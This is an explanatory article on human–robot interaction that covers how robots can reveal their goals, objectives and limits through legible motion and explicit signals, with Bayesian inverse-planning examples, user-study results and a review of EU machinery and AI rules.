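# How robots and AI systems can show people their objectives and their limits

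## What does a person need to know about a robot, and what can its behaviour tell them?

Human–robot interaction is the study of people and robots that share a task, a room or a road. One problem in the field is that a person near a working robot has to guess what it is about to do and why, often with little to go on except the way it moves. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) points out that most robot motion is purely functional. Industrial arms move to pack parts and vacuum robots move to pick up dust. That works well when a robot is alone, but a person watching it will draw conclusions from its motion whether or not the engineer planned for that.

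Suppose a person and a robot arm are clearing a table together, and two cups remain side by side. The arm starts to move, and the person wants to take whichever cup it leaves, so they need to know its goal. A goal is the end state the arm is currently moving towards, which here is gripping either the left cup or the right one.

A person who knows the robot's goal can work out who takes which cup, but not much else. They can't tell why the arm swung so wide around their elbow, or whether it will do so again when the robot is carrying a stack of plates and time is short. To work that out, they need some grasp of the robot's objective, the score its planner is designed to maximize, which determines how much time the robot gives up to keep farther away from them. The same objective guides all of the robot's choices, even though its goal changes with every cup.

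Suppose the robot grips the cup but can't lift it because it is too heavy. An onlooker who sees a motionless arm may not be able to tell whether the robot has failed or is waiting. They lack knowledge of the robot's limits, which *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) divides into what the robot was attempting and why it cannot do it. A person who knows what the robot was attempting can step in and lift the cup, and if they also know why it failed, they can make a fair guess about whether it can lift the next heavy object. A failure on its own often shows neither, since a robot may fail before it has moved far enough for anyone to see what the task was.

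### Trajectories and reward functions

A trajectory is the sequence of positions a robot passes through over time. For a car, this means roughly where it is on the road at each moment; for a robot arm, it means the configuration of all its joints. Planning software scores possible trajectories and uses the scores to pick one. The formula for the score is called the reward function, or objective.

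*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where the goal is obvious but the objective is not. A self-driving car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but there is another car in the lane it needs. The self-driving car brakes suddenly and merges behind the other car. A passenger who knows that the self-driving car puts safety far above efficiency would expect the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened, even though both know where the car is going.

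Reward functions often take the form of a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the trajectory. Two features are enough to reproduce the passenger's surprise. Let "progress" measure how quickly the car gets where it is going and "crowding" measure how close it comes to other cars, and let the score be progress minus *w* times crowding. The weight *w* is the car's driving style in one number. With made-up values for the two ways of merging:

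| Manoeuvre | Progress | Crowding | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up, merge in front | 10 | 6 | 7 | −2 |
| Brake, merge behind | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The car with the low weight cuts in front and the car with the high weight brakes. The two cars share the same road, the same goal and the same features, and the weight alone separates them. (Huang and colleagues use more features than this, among them turning and acceleration, but the principle does not change.)

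Huang and colleagues say explicitly that users need only a qualitative sense of the trade-off, such as "this car gives way", and do not have to work out *w*. The test of this sense is whether they can anticipate what the car will do in a situation they have not seen before.

### Why people see purpose in movement

People see movement as purposeful from a very early age, even in things that look nothing like people. Psychologists who study infants explain this by the principle of rational action. In a talk written for roboticists, *What should a robot learn from an infant*, Gergely states that actions serve to bring about some future state, and that an agent does this by the most efficient means its situation allows.

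The principle ties together an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, and Gergely argues that one-year-olds can infer any one of these from the other two. Adults watching the arm can do the same. If the table is clear and the hand moves straight towards the left cup, the left cup is probably the goal. If they know that the left cup is the goal, they can predict a straight path to it. If the hand takes a detour to a cup they know is the goal, something they cannot see is probably in the way.

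None of this requires believing that the robot has a mind. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) describes infants' version of this reasoning as "non-mentalistic" because it relates behaviour to an end state and physical obstacles, without reference to beliefs or desires. According to *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007), infants apply it to hands, puppets, robots and geometric shapes.

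Some such assumption is unavoidable, because movement alone does not determine a goal. Csibra and Gergely use the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and the pouring fits all four aims. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, in which the data fit many causes and only extra assumptions can narrow them down. Efficiency is one such assumption. Csibra and Gergely discuss two alternatives, and both look weaker for robots. An onlooker can remember what a similar action led to last time, but this does not help with an unfamiliar machine. Or they can ask what they would be after if they moved like that, but this presumes that the actor has a body and abilities roughly like their own, which a robot arm lacks.

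However, the efficiency assumption can mislead people about a robot's goal if they don't know its limits. Csibra and Gergely warn that an observer who knows too little about an actor's constraints will attribute the wrong goal, and these constraints are largely what a stranger doesn't know about a robot. Suppose a robot's arm curves to the right only because one of its joints cannot turn any further. A person across the table who doesn't know this will think the arm is reaching for the cup on the right.

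Inefficient behaviour can also be a clue to what a person or robot has perceived. *Perceptual teleology* gives the example of someone who reaches straight for an object despite an obstacle in the way. An observer may then realise that the person has not seen the obstacle. An engineer who saw a robot arm do this would suspect a problem with its camera.

### Bayes' rule, from a movement to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into arithmetic. Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. They propose that observers run this in reverse: they start from the actions and work back to the goal that would have produced them. The tool for running it in reverse is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

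P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal, given the movement so far. The first term on the right is the probability of that movement if the robot had this goal. The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so computing the right side for every candidate goal and scaling the results to add up to one gives the probability of each goal.

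In the example of the two cups, suppose the onlooker starts with a prior of one half for each cup (all numbers here are invented). The cups stand close together, so a direct reach for the right cup looks at first much like a direct reach for the left one. An arm reaching for the right cup might start with this movement 50 times in 100, and an arm reaching for the left cup 40 times in 100. The probability of the right cup is then 50/(50 + 40), or about 56%, so the onlooker has learned very little. Suppose the arm curves out to the right instead. This movement is unusual for either cup, but an arm reaching for the right cup might make it 10 times in 100, and an arm reaching for the left cup once in 100. The probability of the right cup is then 10/11, or about 91%.

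The odd movement is more informative because only its relative likelihood under each possible goal matters. A movement can be unlikely under every goal and still leave little doubt about which one the robot is pursuing.

The prior can also favour the other cup. If the person has just asked the robot for the left cup, they might start out 80% sure that it will reach for that one, and the same bowed movement then makes them only about 71% sure that it is reaching for the right cup.

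The principle of rational action enters through the first term on the right, which is high for efficient movements towards a goal and low for wasteful ones. Baker and colleagues allow for noise, so a slightly clumsy path makes a goal less probable without ruling it out. People can often tell what someone is trying to do even when the attempt fails, and can then help. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) starts from this observation and models the actor as a planner with limited foresight that replans as it goes, so a failed or backtracking attempt is still evidence about its goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same inversion to infer an agent's beliefs along with its goal.

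Real onlookers seem to reason roughly this way in simple scenes, but may not in complicated ones. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) describes a robot in a complicated layout with two doors. A Bayesian model that accounts for the whole layout identifies the green door as the robot's goal. People may conclude that the robot is heading for the orange door, because the layout is too complicated for them to see that its path to the green one is efficient.

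### From many choices to an objective

The same reasoning works when the unknown is a set of weights instead of a cup. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour scores well under it. This is the inverse of reinforcement learning, in which a machine has the reward function and must find the behaviour.

In the table's merging example, the two manoeuvres score the same when *w* is 1. An onlooker can therefore rule out every weight above 1 if the car cuts in front, and every weight below 1 if it brakes. One merge still leaves a wide range of possible weights, since a car with a weight of 0.1 and a car with a weight of 0.9 would both cut in front. The onlooker would need to see other merges, with tighter or looser gaps, to tell them apart.

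On an empty road there is no crowding, so *w* multiplies zero and every version of the car behaves the same way. Huang and colleagues give the example of a highway with no other cars nearby, where the car keeps to its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance. A passenger could ride on quiet roads for weeks and grow comfortable with the car without learning anything about how it merges. To learn a robot's objective, people need to see situations in which different objectives would lead to different behaviour.

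Engineers generally use IRL to let machines learn what people want. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that a person observes the robot and infers its objective. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going*, identify IRL's central assumption as an actor whose behaviour is close to optimal. A robot can satisfy that assumption fairly well. The difficulty now lies with the human learner, because people cannot reliably distinguish a perfectly optimal trajectory from one that is very slightly worse, and so cannot rule out candidate objectives as cleanly as the arithmetic above suggests.

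### The robot's model of its observer

If people infer a robot's goal and objective by a process that a programmer can write down, the robot's software can run that process too. Before the robot moves, the software can predict what an onlooker would conclude from each possible movement and choose one that leads to the correct conclusion. Most of the research on readable robots rests on this idea. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) states the idea in general form. The robot has an internal state that the person cannot see, such as a goal, a set of reward weights or a level of confidence. The person updates a belief about that state by Bayes' rule, and the robot picks the actions that will make the person believe most strongly in the correct value. The part of the software that represents the person is called the observer model.

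The result is an arm that bows out to the right on purpose in the cups example, and a choice of which situations to show a new passenger in the car example. The title *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) sums up the logic. Planning goes from goal to action, and inverse planning goes from action to goal. The robot plans its actions by considering what goal an observer would infer from them. Dragan compares this to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what listeners take a speaker to mean beyond the literal words.

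Dragan concedes that the systems she describes communicate because designers wrote this into their objective by hand, whereas a robot that properly understood its effect on people ought to communicate simply because the task goes better. The method also requires a model of what the observer regards as efficient, and Dragan and Srinivasa call finding this out for each observer a key challenge. A robot with the wrong model may make an extra effort to communicate and still not be understood.

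Predictable motion, such as a direct reach for a cup, matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion, such as a reach that bows outwards, lets someone who does not know the goal infer it early and correctly. The two may coincide when there is one cup on the table, but they can conflict when there are two. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) compares legible motion to the neat handwriting in a letter, which someone else has to read, and predictable motion to the scrawl a friend would expect to find in a diary. Animators use the broader word "readable" for a character or robot whose present and next actions viewers can easily make out.

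All of these describe implicit signals, which the robot gives through its own movement and posture. Explicit signals use a separate channel such as text, speech, lights or a display, and the observer's inferences matter for them too. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) considers a robot that announces the steps of its plan one at a time and must choose which to announce first. The most informative order tends to start with the steps that directly achieve the goal, even though the robot will often carry those out last.

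## Why should a robot tell people what it is trying to do and what it cannot do?

A robot that plans its movements using a model of how observers will interpret them needs more complicated software and often takes longer to do its work. Designers accept these drawbacks to keep people safe, to give them accurate expectations, and to let them help when the robot fails or object when its objective is wrong. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

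### A robot that is planning looks idle

A robot arm usually stays still while its computer plans a movement, then starts abruptly. During the pause, a person nearby can't tell whether the arm is planning, waiting or switched off, and may step into its path. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) reports that even robotics researchers occasionally mistook a robot that was planning for an idle one, and that darting arms and moving treads had narrowly missed them.

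Takayama and colleagues mention the near misses in passing, without a count or dates, so readers cannot tell how often they happened. But the people involved knew that robots pause to plan, and a visitor to the laboratory would have had even less reason to stand back. The researchers proposed filling the pause with visible preparation, as an animator would, such as having the robot look in the direction it is about to turn.

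### What people assume a robot can do

People may hand a robot something it will drop because they overestimate it, or leave it unused because they underestimate it. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, expect both errors to be common, because few people have used a robot and most get their ideas from science fiction and popular culture.

An online experiment with 186 people in the United States tested how a robot's behaviour affects people's ideas of what it can do. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching a meal from a microwave while an actor washed dishes beside it. The robot either carried the meal away or dropped it. It also either gave warnings ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted about basketball, did both or did neither, which made eight versions in all. Each participant saw two versions. They rated from 1 to 7 how capable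 each robot was of fourteen physical tasks, such as doing laundry and looking after children, and chose the more capable robot for each task.

| What the robot did | Mean rating for physical tasks | How often viewers chose it as more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Carried the meal away | 5.30 | 69% |
| Dropped the meal | 4.04 | 31% |
| Spoke | 4.74 | 60% |
| Stayed silent | 4.35 | 40% |
| Chatted and carried the meal away | 5.59 | 79% |
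| Gave warnings and carried the meal away | 5.18 | 66% |
| Chatted and dropped the meal | 3.93 | 29% |
| Gave warnings and dropped the meal | 4.14 | 31% |

Dropping the meal understandably lowered the ratings, but speaking raised them, even though being able to talk about basketball does not make a robot better at gripping a tray. Cha and colleagues suggest that viewers took speech as a sign of human intelligence and so assumed the robot could also do the physical tasks, which most people find easy.

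The warnings seem to have given people a more realistic picture of the robot. Some participants commented that the warnings "revealed its limitations", and viewers who had heard them were less surprised when the robot dropped the meal. The ratings fit this, since the gap between success and failure was about 1.7 points for the robot that chatted and 1.0 for the one that gave warnings. However, the interaction between speech and success was not statistically significant, so the comments are better evidence than the last four rows of the table.

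The experiment measured people's beliefs and did not test the robot on the fourteen tasks. It therefore shows that an irrelevant cue can raise people's estimates, but not how far those estimates exceed the truth. It also covers only first impressions from video.

A smaller experiment in the same paper found the opposite error. Participants watched the robot fetch the meal in 2.3 minutes and in 1.15 minutes, which was much faster than robots of the time could do it. They noticed the difference, but the mean ratings of the two robots, 3.66 and 4.00, did not differ significantly. Some said the faster robot was still too slow, or that its speed had no bearing on other tasks. This result is less reliable than the one about speech, because the paper gives the number of participants as 20 in one sentence and 14 in another.

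If people discount a robot's real improvement but give it credit for small talk, designers can't rely on its ordinary behaviour to show people accurately what it can do. They have to decide which abilities and limits to make obvious.

### Helping after a failure, and deciding who is at fault

When the arm from the earlier example stops with its hand on the cup, how the person should help depends on why it stopped. They should lift the cup if it is too heavy for the arm, turn it if the camera can't see the handle, and step back if they are standing too close. If they know only that the arm has stopped, they may do the wrong thing or nothing.

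Kwon and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when a robot acknowledges an incapability, it limits the damage to people's opinion of it and can sometimes become more likeable, which psychologists call the pratfall effect. In their own experiment, people were more willing to work again with a robot whose movements showed what it was trying to do and why it could not. These findings may ease the worry a manufacturer might have that a robot that draws attention to its failures will put customers off.

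People also have to decide whom to hold responsible for an outcome, and they do not always judge by what caused it. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) found that people gave more blame, and more credit, to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that did not, even when the autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the outcome.

Such errors affect other people too. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants on accidents in which a human and a machine had both acted autonomously. When participants blamed one more, they blamed the other less. So if hospital staff blame a delivery robot for arriving late when someone had left a trolley across the corridor, they are less likely to ask about the trolley. People can also be wrongly blamed for a robot's errors. *Who Is Responsible?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds, without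 measurements, that people may expect members of certain social groups to make up for these errors, and that already disadvantaged groups may get a disproportionate share of the blame if they don't.

Transparency should help people assign blame for a robot's failures. According to Kwon and colleagues, who rely on earlier research, observers assign blame more accurately when they know what caused the failure. However, the manufacturer writes the software that produces the explanation and has an interest in who gets blamed. "The cup exceeds my weight limit" may be true and still draw attention to the customer who filled the cup and away from the engineer who chose a weak motor.

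### Noticing that the objective is wrong

A person who understands a robot's objective can notice when it is wrong. Suppose the designers of the self-driving car meant to make it cautious by giving crowding a weight of 2, but entered 0.5 by mistake. The mistake stays hidden until the car has to merge in traffic, when it can hurt someone. If the manufacturer first shows passengers a few well-chosen merges, they will learn that the car cuts in and can object before they ride in it.

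Huang and colleagues make a similar point when they write that transparent objectives matter in the long term for AI systems that are trustworthy and beneficial to people. Two problems must be solved before this argument can lead to a working safeguard. First, Huang and colleagues tested whether people could anticipate the car's driving, but people who anticipate bad driving may not recognise it as a fault, because they may suppose that the engineers had a good reason for it. Second, their method assumes that the person already knows which features go into the score. If the designers forgot to include cyclists, examples chosen to teach the trade-off between speed and distance to other cars might never show a cyclist, and the passenger would be confident but wrong about how the car will drive. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how people and robots can reach a common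 understanding of the features.

### What signalling costs

Takayama and colleagues acknowledge that their expressive movements make the robot's task longer. An arm that bows outwards to reveal its goal also travels farther than one that reaches directly, so it probably uses more energy. A robot packing boxes in an empty hall gains nothing from this. When a person shares the work, the time the two take together matters more, and Kwon and colleagues cite evidence that legible motion improves joint performance. If the robot's reach takes one second longer but its partner hesitates for two seconds less, the pair finish sooner.

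Signals can also wear people out. Several participants in the speech experiment said the warnings were tiresome after watching only two videos. In a warehouse where forty robots announce every reversal, workers would probably stop listening. Expressive movement has a drawback too, since a sweeping reach takes up room that the person may need.

The best answer to this is to signal less often. A robot with a model of what onlookers infer from its movement can signal only when its ordinary movement would mislead them. But if the model is wrong, the robot could stay silent when someone needs a warning.

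Privacy is harder to protect when a robot makes its goals obvious. If a hospital robot's destination is clear from the way it moves, visitors can tell which patient it is going to. If a home robot explains aloud why it is fetching pills, it also tells any guests who are there. Designers can send the explanation to the owner's phone instead, but anyone nearby can still see how the robot moves. They could make its next few movements easy to predict while keeping its final destination unclear, so that passers-by can avoid a collision. People who work with the robot would then need another way to learn its goal.

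Even a robot that does its job well has reason to explain its limits, because people who watch it succeed learn what it can do in those situations but little about where its abilities end. After seeing it lift a hundred light cups without trouble, they cannot tell that it will fail to lift a full jug. Some engineers may still feel that such a robot has no need to explain itself. The table gives them some support, because succeeding at the task raised the ratings by about 1.3 points, while speaking raised them by only 0.4.

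### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (Council of the EU, 2023) partly supports those engineers' view. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then protect people against the hazards that remain, and only then inform users about the leftover risks, so they cannot use a warning light as a substitute for making a robot's arm safer.

Annex III of the regulation, which lists safety requirements, requires that machinery not start unexpectedly. Normally the operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning by sound or light before it starts, early enough for people to get away or stop it from starting. A machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. A robot arm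 that pauses to plan before handling each cup therefore does not seem to need a warning each time, if the manufacturer has dealt with the danger in another way.

A clause on ergonomics goes further for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to tell operators clearly about its planned actions, including "what it is going to do and why". The clause also requires the machine to respond suitably to people, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. It is one of several measures to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress, so the lawmakers were considering the operator's state of mind as well as collisions.

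The clause has large gaps. It covers planned actions but does not mention what the machine cannot do. It protects operators, whereas the rule on start-up warnings protects anyone exposed to the danger. It also depends on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define. The testing company Intertek (2025) reports considerable debate among AI practitioners and lawyers over what the term includes. A robot with a fixed, hand-written planner may well fall outside it, although its movements can puzzle an onlooker as much as those of a robot the term covers. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement in full, the annex lets them come as close as possible.

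The regulation also requires that it be possible to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe, but this helps only if somebody notices that it needs correcting. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, says autonomous mobile machines must send information and alerts to a supervisor who can stop them, restart them or bring them to a safe position. The regulation's main provisions apply from 20 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

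Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to describe the system's capabilities and limitations in the instructions for use. These instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system, so a person who meets the robot in a corridor will probably never read them.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed that duty along with the others for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The official reason was that the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

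The same law also removes most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from machinery, which matters more for many robots than the delay. Robots that count as machinery would otherwise have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 according to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. Those requirements will determine whether the makers of these robots have to describe limitations as Article 13 of the AI Act requires. Robots that count as toys or medical devices stay under the AI Act, but the amended text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu allows Articles 9 to 15, including Article 13, to be limited where product law protects people at least as well.

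### Standards for humanoid robots

Laws of this kind leave the details to technical standards, and for humanoid robots, work on signals is at an early stage. A working group called HRI4Humanoids is collecting expert advice through a survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*. The group plans common terms and technical specifications for gaze, pointing, gesture and posture, sound, touch, distance and timing. Respondents are first asked whether they accept the existing international definition of a humanoid robot, which suggests that much is still unsettled. The categories are channels of communication, so they do not specify what a robot should convey through them, such as that it has failed or is still planning.

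Research on humanoid safety has focused on other problems. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer with standards or people's trust. The review also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

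## How can a movement reveal which goal a robot is heading for?

European law will soon require some machines to tell their operators what they are about to do, but it doesn't specify how. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictability and legibility are different properties of a movement and often conflict. A predictable movement is one people expect, while a legible one shows them the robot's goal. Roboticists had tended to assume that if an arm in front of two cups moved as people expected, they would see which cup it was reaching for.

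### Two inferences in opposite directions

Predictability depends on inferring a movement from a goal. For example, someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee expects them to pour beans into the grinder. Legibility depends on inferring the goal from the movement, as when someone sees the colleague pouring beans and guesses that they want coffee.

When two cups stand side by side, the first half of a robot arm's direct reach for the right cup is also a nearly direct reach for the left one. To reveal its goal sooner, the arm has to leave the expected path, which makes its movement less predictable.

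### From a cost to a probability

Dragan and colleagues start with a cost function, C, which measures how inefficient a trajectory looks to the observer. C could be path length, for example. It describes what the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from the objective its planner uses.

In the model, the observer expects the cheapest trajectory, and the probability of any other shrinks exponentially as its cost rises. This is also the predictability score:

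predictability = exp(−C)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, and the cost function supplies the likelihoods that the earlier example with the cups had to invent. For each goal, take all the trajectories that lead there from the start, and ask what share of their total probability belongs to the ones that begin with the observed movement. There are infinitely many such trajectories, so Dragan and Srinivasa use a standard shortcut, Laplace's method, which estimates each total from its cheapest member. The result is:

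P(G | movement so far) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G)) × P(G)

S is the start, Q is where the hand is now and G is a candidate goal. C(S→Q) is the cost so far, V(Q→G) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S→G) is the lowest cost of getting from S to G. P(G) is the prior probability of G.

The fraction measures how efficient the movement would be if G were the robot's goal. It equals 1 if the hand is still on the best path to G, and it falls towards 0 as the detour grows.

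The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the robot scales the results to add up to one. In the model, the observer's belief therefore depends on where the hand is and not on how it got there. Real people probably do take the path into account, for example when a hand lurches towards the left cup and comes back.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

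legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger for early moments. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest T − t, the time remaining in a movement of total duration T. A reach that reveals the robot's goal only at the last instant therefore scores poorly.

### A worked example with two goals

In this example, the cost of a movement is the length of its path. The robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and there are cups at (−3, 4) and (3, 4), each 5 units away. The observer considers the two cups equally likely to be the goal. The robot's goal is the cup at (3, 4).

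Suppose the hand moves one unit along the straight line to the right cup, to (0.6, 0.8). It is now 4 units from the right cup and about 4.82 from the left one. The full path to the right cup is 5 units, which is the minimum, so the fraction for the right cup is 1. Going to the left cup from here would make the full path 5.82 units, 0.82 more than the minimum, so its fraction is exp(−0.82), about 0.44. The probability of the right cup is 1/(1 + 0.44), about 0.69.

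If the hand instead moves one unit directly to the right, to (1, 0), the detour adds 0.47 units to the path to the right cup and 1.66 to the path to the left one. The fractions are about 0.62 and 0.19, so the probability that the hand is heading for the right cup is about 0.77.

If the hand then heads straight for the cup, the two reaches compare as follows:

| Distance travelled | Straight to the right cup | One unit right, then straight to the cup |
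|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The detour's advantage comes early and is gone by the third unit, which is why the weighting matters. At constant speed, the legibility score is about 0.77 for the straight reach and 0.81 for the detour. But the detour is about 9% longer, and under the model it is 0.62 times as probable as the straight path.

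The model's probabilities depend on the units used to measure distance. In units a tenth as long, every distance in the same scene would be ten times larger, and the model would give the right cup a probability of 0.9997 after the same first stretch of the straight reach. The model therefore needs a weight for how much a given amount of wasted movement counts, and only data from real observers can determine that weight.

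### Bending the path step by step

With this score, a robot can compare two given paths, but it still has to find a good one. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, solved this with gradient ascent, which improves a path through many small changes:

1. Start with the most predictable path, stored as a list of points along the way.
2. For each point, compute the small shift that would raise the legibility score fastest.
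3. Spread these shifts along the path so that it stays smooth, and move the path a little in that direction.
4. Repeat with the new path.

As a formula, each round is:

new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇legibility

The gradient ∇legibility is the set of shifts from step 2, η limits the size of the step, and M⁻¹ does the spreading.

With each round, the path bulges further away from the other cup. Animators exaggerate movement on purpose for the same effect, but this robot's exaggeration results from the score, without anyone having programmed it in.

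The amount of exaggeration depends on the scene. The path bends more when the cups are closer together, because a direct reach is then more ambiguous, and when they are close to the hand, because the robot could still easily switch cups. With three cups in a row, the most legible reach for the middle one is the direct reach, because a bend to either side would suggest a different cup. To make the goal clear, the optimised movement may pass much closer to an obstacle beside the path than people expect. Engineers should keep this in mind when the obstacle is a person.

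The method has two practical weaknesses. It may settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting path. It also needs to know the lowest cost of reaching each goal from every point. When the cost is simple, a formula gives this value, and Dragan and Srinivasa computed legible reaches for a seven-jointed arm in real time. When the cost also includes avoiding obstacles, no such formula exists, and the robot needs an approximation.

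### When exaggeration goes too far

If it runs long enough, the method can produce absurd movements. Dragan and Srinivasa proved this for the measure they used in practice to score movements, the sum of squared velocities, which is smallest for a direct reach. The smallest possible sum for the rest of a movement grows with the square of the distance left to travel. In the example with the two cups, the squared distance to the left cup exceeds the squared distance to the right cup by 12 times the hand's horizontal position. The probability the model gives the right cup therefore keeps rising as the hand moves farther right, so every round of the method pushes the path farther out.

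A real observer would give up long before that, and might decide that the robot is broken or has some other goal. The model can't represent either possibility. Its probabilities for the two cups must add up to one, so any movement that makes the left cup less likely makes the right cup more likely, however bizarre the movement is.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to limit the cost of the whole path to β. They call the set of paths under this limit a trust region, because they trust the observer model only there. While the path is under the limit, the robot bends it as before. Once the path reaches the limit, the robot removes the part of each change that would raise the cost and keeps the rest, so the path can still change shape. In the worked example, a β of 5.5 would allow the one-unit detour, which has a total length of 5.47, but not a two-unit detour, which has a total length of 6.12.

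The limit keeps the robot out of situations where the model fails, but as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, it does not fix the model. Someone also has to choose β, and the right value may vary with the scene and the observer.

### What viewers understood

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether predictability and legibility conflict, in an experiment that Dragan and Srinivasa report in detail. The researchers recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to watch videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each character made two reaches, one with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. The researchers slowed the videos down, and they cropped out the human's head so that his gaze would not reveal the goal.

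One group drew the path they expected for a known goal, then watched the reach and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their drawing. Predictable reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average than legible ones. The other group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess earned 0 points, and a correct guess earned more the earlier it came. Legible reaches averaged 6.75 points and predictable ones 5.73, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at random times.

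Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in the answers. The predictability result also failed for HERB, the only real robot of the three, because people found its legible reach at least as expected as its direct one. (It may be shaky for the human as well. The paper counts him as a success but prints a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.)

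To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came in from the right. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. They had no shared idea of an efficient reach for this robot, so no single cost function could have matched them all. This is a problem for the whole approach because the legibility score uses the same cost function.

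Dragan and Srinivasa then tested the trust region with the dot. They recruited 320 people online and kept data from 297. Each person watched a video of one of seven paths and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. The paths ranged from fully predictable to a β of 320. Scores rose with β up to 40, and the size of the trust region explained about 20% of the variation, a much larger effect than in the earlier experiment.

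Beyond 40, Dragan and Srinivasa expected the scores to fall, but they did not fall significantly. The distribution of the answers suggested why. With the wildest path, people tended to stop the video either near the start or near the end, so the measure captured little about the confusing middle part. In a follow-up, 90 people watched exactly the first half of a path and then guessed the goal. Their confidence, counted as negative when the guess was wrong, was highest for the path with a β of 40, compared with the predictable path and the wildest one. Those who saw the wildest path also believed much more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.02.)

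The follow-up supports a limit on exaggeration, at least for a dot on a screen and people who were only watching. Collaboration makes other demands, but Dragan reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that legible motion helped there too, though by less than predictable motion improved on purely functional motion.

### Where the observer is standing

The original method assumes that the observer knows the robot's exact position at every moment. But the view depends on where the observer is, and a bend to the right may be almost invisible to someone sitting beside the arm. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa project the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees, as a camera would, and have the robot optimise a cost computed in that image.

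The robot exaggerates its movement differently when it is viewed from the side. From there, the more distant bottle appears higher in the image, so the arm bends upwards when reaching for that bottle.

The model also accounts for objects that block the view. While the arm is hidden, the observer knows only where it disappeared and how much time has passed, so the model spreads its estimate over the places the arm could have reached by now. Changing the hidden part of the path doesn't affect what the observer infers, so the gradient there is zero. The robot therefore exaggerates its motion where people can see it and moves more directly where they can't, which leaves more of its cost limit for the visible parts.

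In a test where a dot moved behind a screen with a small window, the method sent the dot past the window so that viewers caught a glimpse of it. In 94 usable responses, this path was significantly more legible than one planned without accounting for the screen. A test of the side view, with 196 responses, also favoured the adapted path, but less clearly. When the dot moved down towards its goal near the end, several people thought it was changing its mind.

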